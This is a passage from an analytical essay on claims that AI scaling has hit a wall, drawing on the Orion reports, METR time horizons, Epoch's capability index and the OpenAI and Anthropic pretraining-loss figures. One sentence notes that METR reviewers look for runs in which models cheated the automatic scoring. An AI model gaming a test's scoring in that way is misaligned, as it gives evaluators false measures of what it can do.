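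Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord called moderate evidence that the rates were rising exponentially. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that he had not plotted the rates against release dates, and that METR seemed to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an older, expensive model.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view. A commenter there proposed checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

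Dividing spending by horizon can also overstate the hourly cost, because the spending on METR's chart is a limit for each task and many tasks cost far less. Suppose a model does one-hour tasks for $1 each and a few four-hour tasks for $10 each. Raising the limit from $1 to $10 lets it finish the four-hour tasks, which might lift its estimated horizon to an hour and a half. Ord's method would divide $10 by 1.5 and get $6.67 an hour, but the model did the short tasks for $1 an hour and the long ones for $2.50.

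METR's records of individual runs avoid this problem. Among successful runs on tasks close to each model's horizon, the typical cost was about 3 percent of what a person would charge, and that share did not rise from one leading model to the next, as Ord had feared it would. Even if spending had been capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon would still have doubled about every three months. Successful runs are probably cheaper than average, so the true share is likely to be higher than 3 percent, but including the failures did not produce an upward trend either.

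On this evidence, the cost of METR's longest tasks has risen mainly because the tasks are longer. That doesn't explain GPQA Diamond, where the questions stayed the same and developers seem to have gained some of the extra accuracy through longer reasoning. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task more generally and could not establish that it had fallen. But Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest, so the results can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

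The best models may still be worth buying even if their cost per hour rises. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* pointed out that comparing costs with an hourly wage treats a task twice as long as worth twice as much, which seems too simple. A customer may pay far more than twice as much for a model that can finish a whole project as for one that needs somebody to break the project into pieces and check each one. The developer's revenue depends on what customers will pay, which pretraining loss does little to predict.

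## What claims of an AI scaling wall were based on

Most claims that AI has hit a wall were about pretraining, and the best-known ones appeared just as developers were shifting their effort to post-training and inference. The narrow claim is that larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains than they used to. This can be true while AI as a whole continues to progress, but people retelling it have often turned it into the broader claim that AI progress is ending.

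### The reports about Orion

In November 2024 The Information reported that the language models behind products such as ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly, even as the number of people using those products soared. The evidence was an unreleased OpenAI model code-named Orion. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), employees who had tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion might not have been reliably better than the existing models at coding.

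The Information reported that gains from pretraining were shrinking, but also that OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* quotes The Information's judgement that the industry was shifting its effort to improving models after their initial training, which might produce "a different type of scaling law". The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened its summary of the same article with "Language model development seems to have hit a ceiling."

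Reuters and Bloomberg published similar reports within days. Together, the three articles described trouble with new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and probably the best-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

Orion's testers would probably have been disappointed even if its training had gone exactly to plan. OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much computation for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, but only about ten times as much pretraining computation for Orion, which it later released as GPT-4.5, as for GPT-4. By the loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.18. If that part is $R$ for GPT-3, the two falls in loss are

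$$R\,(1 - 100^{-0.18}) \approx 0.56R$$

$$0.44R\,(1 - 10^{-0.18}) \approx 0.15R$$

The second jump is about a quarter the size of the first, although nothing in the formula resembles a wall. The calculation is rough, because OpenAI didn't train GPT-3 in the proportions the formula recommends, and the quality users experience isn't proportional to a model's loss. Still, a tenfold increase in computation shouldn't produce a second jump as large as GPT-4's, so anyone who expected one was expecting too much.

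On 18 December 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor published *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay that criticised both sides. Until a month earlier, they wrote, the industry had expected model scaling to continue for the foreseeable future. Willison (2024) summarised the new consensus they were examining as the view that model scaling was dead and that inference scaling, which uses more computation on each answer, would take over. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor thought it premature to declare model scaling dead. They also thought industry leaders' forecasts were worth little, because those leaders had changed their story so quickly and had commercial reasons to promote whichever story suited their next product.

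Narayanan and Kapoor had argued the previous June, in the *AI hype* section of their newsletter, that scaling would eventually run out and that only the timing was uncertain. They expected inference scaling to bring quick gains in the short term, spread unevenly across different kinds of work. That forecast has held up better than either of the positions they criticised.

### The reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

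*What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot* (Nusca, 2025) appeared in Fortune the day before OpenAI released Orion. Two former employees said that OpenAI had meant the model to be GPT-5, but it had reportedly struggled to get significant improvements over GPT-4. Fortune concluded that OpenAI's approach of building ever larger models on ever more data "had reached the top of the curve". Orion was also to be OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers.

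The article gives good evidence that Orion fell short of OpenAI's hopes, but it doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working. The comparison with Llama 3 suggests that GPT-4.5 gained at least as much from its extra pretraining as expected. However, post-training had become the cheaper way to improve a model.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, much of the debate was about its time horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's new figures. GPT-5 completed half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At 80 percent reliability, the horizon had risen only from 20 minutes to 25. One reader replied that this was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which the horizon grows faster and faster, and doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's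 horizon that year. No model did, and the best measured horizon at the end of 2025 was about five hours.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August. It fell far short, but Greenblatt also calculated how quickly it had been doubling.

| Period | Days to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
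| Long-run average | 210 | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 | 6.5-fold |

Progress was therefore about 50 percent faster than its historical rate, but people were disappointed because they had expected it to be even faster. Frequent releases probably added to the disappointment by making each improvement smaller. At the 2025 rate, customers would see a 6.5-fold improvement from a company that released one model a year, but 17 percent with each release from an industry that released a leading model every month. GPT-5's horizon was 25 percent longer than that of Grok 4, which METR had added to its chart less than three weeks earlier.

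### Stanford's panel on the limits of scaling

The most authoritative claim of a scaling wall came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts every five years where the field stands. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel that wrote the November 2026 edition. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's main findings. The first is that scaling, which the panel defines as using ever more computation and data, drove the main advances of the past five years but is "running into data and compute constraints". The panel thinks these constraints are shifting the frontier towards reasoning and towards computation done while a model is answering.

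The news site The Next Web ran *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) under the headline "Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road". Constantin explains that new high-quality data is running short and that the computation for leading models costs too much. The study's panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to matter more in future.

In its twelfth finding, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues, which rules out reading the headline as the broad claim. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a notice for Wooldridge's talk on the report, says the talk will explain why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

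Unlike the Orion reports, the panel's claim is based on inputs, namely the supply of text and the price of computation, rather than a measure of what the models can do. The Digital Insider cites an earlier paper, from June 2024, which projected that AI companies would use up the stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can respond to a shortage by filtering their text better, generating new text with models or training on tasks, so a limit on one input doesn't determine when models will stop improving.

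The word "scaling" also causes some confusion here. If it means pretraining on more text, the panel may well be right that it faces limits. But the shift the panel describes, from pretraining to reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, still counts as scaling if the word covers any increase in the computation used for AI.

### A scale made from many benchmarks

Testing the broad claim requires a measure of finished models that stays useful for years, and few benchmarks do. Stanford HAI reported in its 2026 index that leading models had gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI. Tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years were reaching their limits within months.

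Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses a version of item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and benchmark $j$ has difficulty $b_j$, the model's expected score is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The slope $a_j$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores it has collected. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

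Here is how three models would do on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Model's ability | Score on easier benchmark (difficulty 140) | Score on harder benchmark (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 73% | 27% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% |

Each model is 20 points better than the one before. Someone who followed only the easier benchmark would see a gain of 46 percentage points and then one of 22, and might conclude that progress had halved, while the harder benchmark alone would show progress doubling. The index treats the two steps as equal. It can place the strongest model even if that model never took the easier benchmark, because the other two models link the two tests.

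A 20-point gain on the index always means the same change in the odds of success on a given benchmark, but it may not always mean the same gain in usefulness. The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and developers pay attention to those abilities.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's scale does have a familiar unit, the time a person needs to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation hires skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, but for others it has to rely on experts' estimates. An AI model then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR scores the results automatically. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model cheated the scoring.

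METR next fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. The exponent $s$ determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two published horizons, 137 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, imply that $s$ is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete roughly nine in ten tasks that take a person ten minutes and a quarter of those that take eight hours.

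The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often read it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

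The human times come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knew the project would often need less time. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and a definite right answer. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged all of the work instead of running automatic checks.

By 2026 METR was running out of long enough tasks, and its test was nearing the limit of what it could measure, like the magazine's light meter in the lantern example. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

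### Whether progress sped up

Both measures rose throughout the period of the wall claims. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether they had also risen faster than before. It used the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

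They fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a particular date. A more flexible curve can always fit past data more closely, but it will predict badly if it has only fitted the noise, so they judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its forecasts for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

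The researchers found strong evidence of acceleration on the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't settle how fast progress had become or whether it would keep speeding up.

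Scores on WeirdML V2 rose along a single straight line. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers had been training their models. Epoch AI suggests this difference as a reason for the constant pace, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Even on WeirdML, improvement was steady, which does not support the broad claim of a scaling wall.

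The acceleration began around the time of the reports on Orion. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in September 2024, already used the new techniques that The Information described. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and extra computation for each answer, because developers adopted all of them within a few months.

The horizon has since grown faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 within weeks, and Cotra, by then at METR, decided that the forecast had been much too low. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is imprecise because METR had few long tasks, but even the bottom of its interval is more than twice the horizon METR first published for GPT-5.

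*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the data behind the chart, covering 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was, but it can't explain the growth after GPT-5, whose horizon was already well past 30 minutes.

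*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend would be wrong if METR had tended to hire stronger people for harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out.

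More recent evidence from inside the companies is conflicting. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the conclusions of METR's review of Anthropic, including an estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings.

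Google DeepMind found no such speed-up. According to Decrypt, the company reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment. In an interview the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, nonetheless said that AI's help in building new models was a major factor in recent gains.

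A steady rise on such an index does not mean that progress is slow. If DeepMind built its index the way Epoch AI built its own, equal steps could correspond to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. DeepMind's explanation for Argon also counts against a wall, because it implies that using more computation still produced better results. The two companies may have progressed at different rates, but neither found that progress had stopped.

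### Work that is harder to check

The measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning works well in these fields because a computer can check the answers, which gives training the reliable signal of success it needs. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up. Narayanan and his co-authors expected a similar pattern from inference scaling.

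METR has begun to test this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

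These results show a low level of ability in 2026, but METR would have to repeat the tests on later models before they could show a plateau. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) has the same limitation. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index.

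*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI to estimate a horizon for everyday work. It compares these estimates with the METR horizon predicted from the best capability scores of September 2026. At 80 percent reliability, the predicted horizon was 26.7 hours, while the estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, lower by factors of 133 and 177. On the trend, the paper reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

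Part of that gap arises because the 26.7-hour figure is for the best model available anywhere, working on tidy tasks. When Naam matched each company's figure to its own model, the factors fell to 33 and 41. Those are still very large differences, though METR's warnings about messy work give reason to expect some difference. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a slower trend, but Naam's argument is the best current reason to think that the benchmark record overstates progress in ordinary work. Naam still calls the models' capabilities impressive and doesn't argue that they have stopped improving.

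### How the claims have fared

| Claim | What it rested on | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs bring smaller gains (November 2024) | Testers' impressions of Orion | Right about Orion, though a smaller gain was predictable |
| Language models have hit a ceiling (retellings of the same reports) | The same impressions | Wrong |
| GPT-5 is behind the boldest forecasts (August 2025) | METR's time horizon | Right about 2025, when progress was still faster than average |
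| Scaling is meeting limits of data and computation (AI100, November 2026) | Supply and cost of inputs | Too early to judge |
| AI gains little in work that is hard to check | Open-ended tests and company data | Too early to judge |

The ceiling claim failed because the people making it judged the whole technology by a disappointing pretraining run. They could have avoided the mistake at the time, because the article they were summarising reported that developers were moving to other methods. A cautious reader in November 2024 could not have known how well those methods would work, but would have had good reason to leave the question open.

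The narrow claim is hard to refute because, under the loss formula, each further tenfold increase in computation reduces loss by less than the one before, so it is always true that returns are diminishing. The claim is informative only if it means that returns have dropped below the formula's prediction, or below what the same money would buy elsewhere. The reports about Orion supported the second version more clearly than the first.

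The AI100 panel was concerned about where data and costs were heading. OpenAI's published losses have fallen faster since early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that was already binding, but the useful evidence on the panel's concern will come from developers' next very large pretraining runs. If developers keep paying for larger runs once cheaper ways to improve their models are available, they presumably still find the gains worthwhile.

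## What the laboratories' own loss figures show

OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Until then, outsiders had argued about whether pretraining had hit a wall, but they had hardly any of the data that could show this. OpenAI's loss was almost flat from early 2023 to late 2025, while its models improved a great deal.

### Thirteen models and one sample of code

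Pachocki sees the many techniques of modern AI mostly as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict an enormous body of text. On that view, loss is the closest thing to a direct measure of progress. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

The figures cover 13 models, all of which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. The table gives some of the losses, with scores from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores and the more precise losses appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of what Anthropic published.

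| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Differences of this size are easy to underrate because token probabilities multiply along a line of code. If OpenAI calculated the losses in the usual way, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47 percent. For a line of 20 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra would give the text that OpenAI's programmers wrote about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 gave it ($e^{20 \times 0.149}$). o3 would give the same line a probability only about 17 percent higher than GPT-4's.

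Yet o3 was a far better model than GPT-4o, scoring 22 points higher with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, probably because OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or closely related ones. If so, part of the line is flat because it measures the same pretraining several times, and nearly all of the improvement came after pretraining.

GPT-4.5 is an exception. It predicted code better than o3 did but scored 12 points lower, so ranking OpenAI's early 2025 models by loss would have put them in the wrong order.

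Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The dates look right, but "almost entirely" leaves out any savings OpenAI may have made by reaching the same loss at lower cost.

### How sharply the line bent

Cotra and Denain, who analysed the data for METR, fitted two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026. If $t$ is the time in years from the break and $L_0$ is the loss at that point, the fit is

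$$L(t) = \begin{cases} L_0 - 0.022\,t & \text{before the break} \\ L_0 - 0.156\,t & \text{after the break} \end{cases}$$

The second slope is 7.1 times the first, though that ratio is less certain than the bend itself. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR puts the ratio between 4 and 10, depending on how one fits the trend.

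The ratio is uncertain because the earlier slope is close to zero, so small changes to that slope change the ratio a lot. Much of the slope seems to come from GPT-3.5, whose loss was about 0.08 higher than GPT-4's. Over the roughly two years from GPT-4 to o3, loss fell by about 0.008, or 0.004 a year. Someone who began the chart at GPT-4 could use the same measurements to report that progress had sped up by a factor of several dozen.

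The release dates on OpenAI's chart add some error too, because a company can delay or rush the release of a finished model. At METR's later rate of 0.16 a year, loss would fall by about 0.12 in nine months. If that fall had actually taken eleven months, the rate would have been 0.13 a year. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. Including it would have mixed a newly trained model with others that had waited for release.

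Even so, the bend remains. Loss fell about 17 times as far between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra as between GPT-4 and o3, and in less time.

### Why capability scores did not bend with it

METR found no break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index that matched the change in pretraining, although one would expect such a large change to show up in what the finished models can do.

The scores in the table give a rough idea of the mismatch. From GPT-4o (May 2024) to o3 (April 2025), the score of OpenAI's models rose by 22 points, or about 24 a year, with no real change in loss. In the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it rose by 27 points, or about 17 a year, and loss fell by 0.141. OpenAI's models therefore gained points no faster in the period that includes the steep fall in loss.

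On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a possible explanation on behalf of the organisation. They suggest, according to Techkoll, that models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many output tokens. Benchmarks let a model write at length before it answers, so a developer can raise scores by improving the use of those tokens while the base model's loss stays about the same. The researchers think the balance between the two abilities has varied over time among OpenAI's models.

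Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The model will finish about 36 percent of such tasks. Now suppose post-training teaches it to check its work and fix half its mistakes. It then gets each step right 99 percent of the time and finishes about 61 percent. Benchmark scores would rise just as much if better pretraining halved the mistakes, but only better pretraining would lower the loss.

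This explanation easily accounts for the years when scores rose and loss didn't improve, but it fits 2026 less well. If the use of output tokens had kept improving at its old pace while prediction improved much faster, the rise in scores should have accelerated. For the explanation to hold, either gains from output tokens slowed at about the time gains from prediction sped up, or loss matters less for benchmarks than one would think. The three researchers propose it as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

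OpenAI's narrow sample may also contribute. Its loss measures how well a model predicts code in one company's style, while capability indexes cover mathematics, science and much else. A model could become much better at predicting that code without improving equally at the rest.

Evidence from individual companies supports the part of METR's explanation that concerns the flat years. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist separated the Epoch index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that continues into late 2026. OpenAI's models accounted for nearly all of the doubling in pace that came with reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

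OpenAI's capability scores sped up while its pretraining loss stayed flat. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later speed-up was the same gain from reinforcement learning, about a year after OpenAI's. Many people instead credit AI agents helping with research, an explanation nobody proposed in 2024, when agents weren't good enough.

### Anthropic's loss over the same years

If pretraining had hit a general limit in 2023, Anthropic's loss should have gone flat as well. It mostly kept falling.

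| Date | Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
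| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that its models predict better. Only the shape of each curve is informative. From March 2023 to early 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by 11 percent, while OpenAI's fell by about 1 percent from GPT-4 to o3. Even these percentages are only roughly comparable, because some of the loss on any text cannot be removed, and that share varies between texts. Anthropic may also have started further behind.

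Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 across Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show the same pattern on a larger scale. But Anthropic's flat period lasted about eight months, and 机器之心 puts the whole fall from mid-2024 to mid-2025 at around 0.012, so the company's loss must have begun to drop again soon after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

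METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the contrast comes from OpenAI's flat start. The size of the speed-up depends on which models are compared. Loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then slightly more slowly, by 0.017 a year, from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5, five months later. If the second period ends at the unreleased November model instead, the rate is 0.043 a year. A doubling is therefore plausible, but these figures don't show a sevenfold jump like OpenAI's.

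Anthropic's figures also contain a small reversal like GPT-4.5's. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a worse loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4. The gap is too small to conclude much from, but evidently a lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score among Anthropic's models either.

### What kept OpenAI's loss flat

A rival with access to much the same public text kept lowering its loss, so the explanation must lie largely with OpenAI. The company may have put its gains into reasoning and cheaper models, or it may have tried to lower the loss and failed. The chart could also be misleading.

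GPT-4o fits the idea that OpenAI used its gains for something other than lowering loss. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about an eighth as many parameters as GPT-4. Under the loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, shrinking a model that much roughly doubles the part of its error due to limited size ($8^{0.3478} \approx 2.1$). Yet GPT-4o's loss was no higher than GPT-4's. If the size estimate is roughly right, OpenAI had improved its methods, its data or both, or had trained on far more text, and had used the benefit to make the model cheaper to run, which is progress in pretraining that a chart of loss doesn't show.

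GPT-4.5 is further evidence that OpenAI chose not to pursue a lower loss, rather than being unable to get below 0.90. The company had reached 0.876 with this model by February 2025, but the models it sold later that year went back to a loss close to GPT-4's. Mowshowitz groups GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. Raschka says that pretraining never plateaued but was "boring", and that most of the attention went to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

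gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives a less flattering account. It was basically common knowledge, gw writes, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then in about March 2026, close to METR's break, came a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied a backlog of ordinary human research. It also had far more computing power than its earlier runs had used, and took advantage of it in a few quick steps.

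The timing is feasible. gw puts five to six months between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three to four months. Runs could also overlap. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and faults METR for leaving it out of the report.

If gw is right, the steep slope is a misleading measure of how fast research advanced in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.149 from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, an average of 0.041 a year, which is about twice the slope METR found before the break and about a quarter of the slope after it. A fall that came from a backlog should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If loss were still dropping by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, gw's account would be hard to defend, and a lasting acceleration, perhaps from AI's help with research,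 would look much more likely.

GPT-4.5 is the weak point in both gw's account and the account based on choice. It shows that OpenAI could lower its loss during the supposed two years of failure, which counts against gw. But OpenAI would hardly have trained such an expensive model if it had decided that lower loss wasn't worth having, and former employees told Fortune that OpenAI had meant it to be GPT-5. The two accounts are largely compatible if OpenAI kept trying to lower its loss, found the results poor value and put its effort into reasoning because that was working.

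Knowing how much computation and research it takes to lower the loss would help to separate a choice from a limit, as it did for lanterns and processors. In early 2025, OpenAI had used about ten times the pretraining computation of GPT-4 and two further years of research to lower its loss by only roughly 0.034. In 2026 it achieved a reduction several times as large within ten months. Nobody outside the company knows whether that took better methods or much larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would answer the question.

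Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and often far less. Anthropic's loss reached its lowest values that year, so better methods must have caused much of the reduction.

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes OpenAI's admission that it has little held-out data. A small sample makes a difference like 0.904 against 0.902 meaningless, but it poorly explains a fall of 0.14 that continues through several models, because all the models were tested on the same text. A hard passage raises every model's loss, so its effect mostly cancels out when one compares them.

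The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could matter more. Suppose the new tokenizer cut the sample into 5 percent fewer tokens, and OpenAI didn't adjust for it. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.859 on GPT-4's tokens ($0.904 \times 0.95$), and the chart would omit an improvement of about 0.05. But the tokenizer change affects only one step, in May 2024. It can't explain why loss stayed level from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025, or why it fell afterwards, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

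The choice of text could create a subtler artefact. A company's codebase has its own libraries, names and conventions. If OpenAI trained its later models on more code of that kind, they would predict the sample better without having improved as much at anything else. That would make the fall in 2026 look too steep and help explain why progress on capability indexes didn't speed up. Anthropic's curve is the best available check, since it comes from different text and models. It supports a much milder acceleration in 2026.

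The flat line therefore seems to be a mostly accurate record of OpenAI's pretraining loss but a poor guide to its pretraining as a whole. During the first half, OpenAI seems to have used its gains to make the model smaller rather than to lower the loss. During the second, difficulty in scaling and the success of reasoning models probably both contributed to the flat loss, though only OpenAI could work out how much each did. A general shortage of text or limit to scaling explains neither half, because Anthropic's loss kept falling.

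### Loss as a limit on developers

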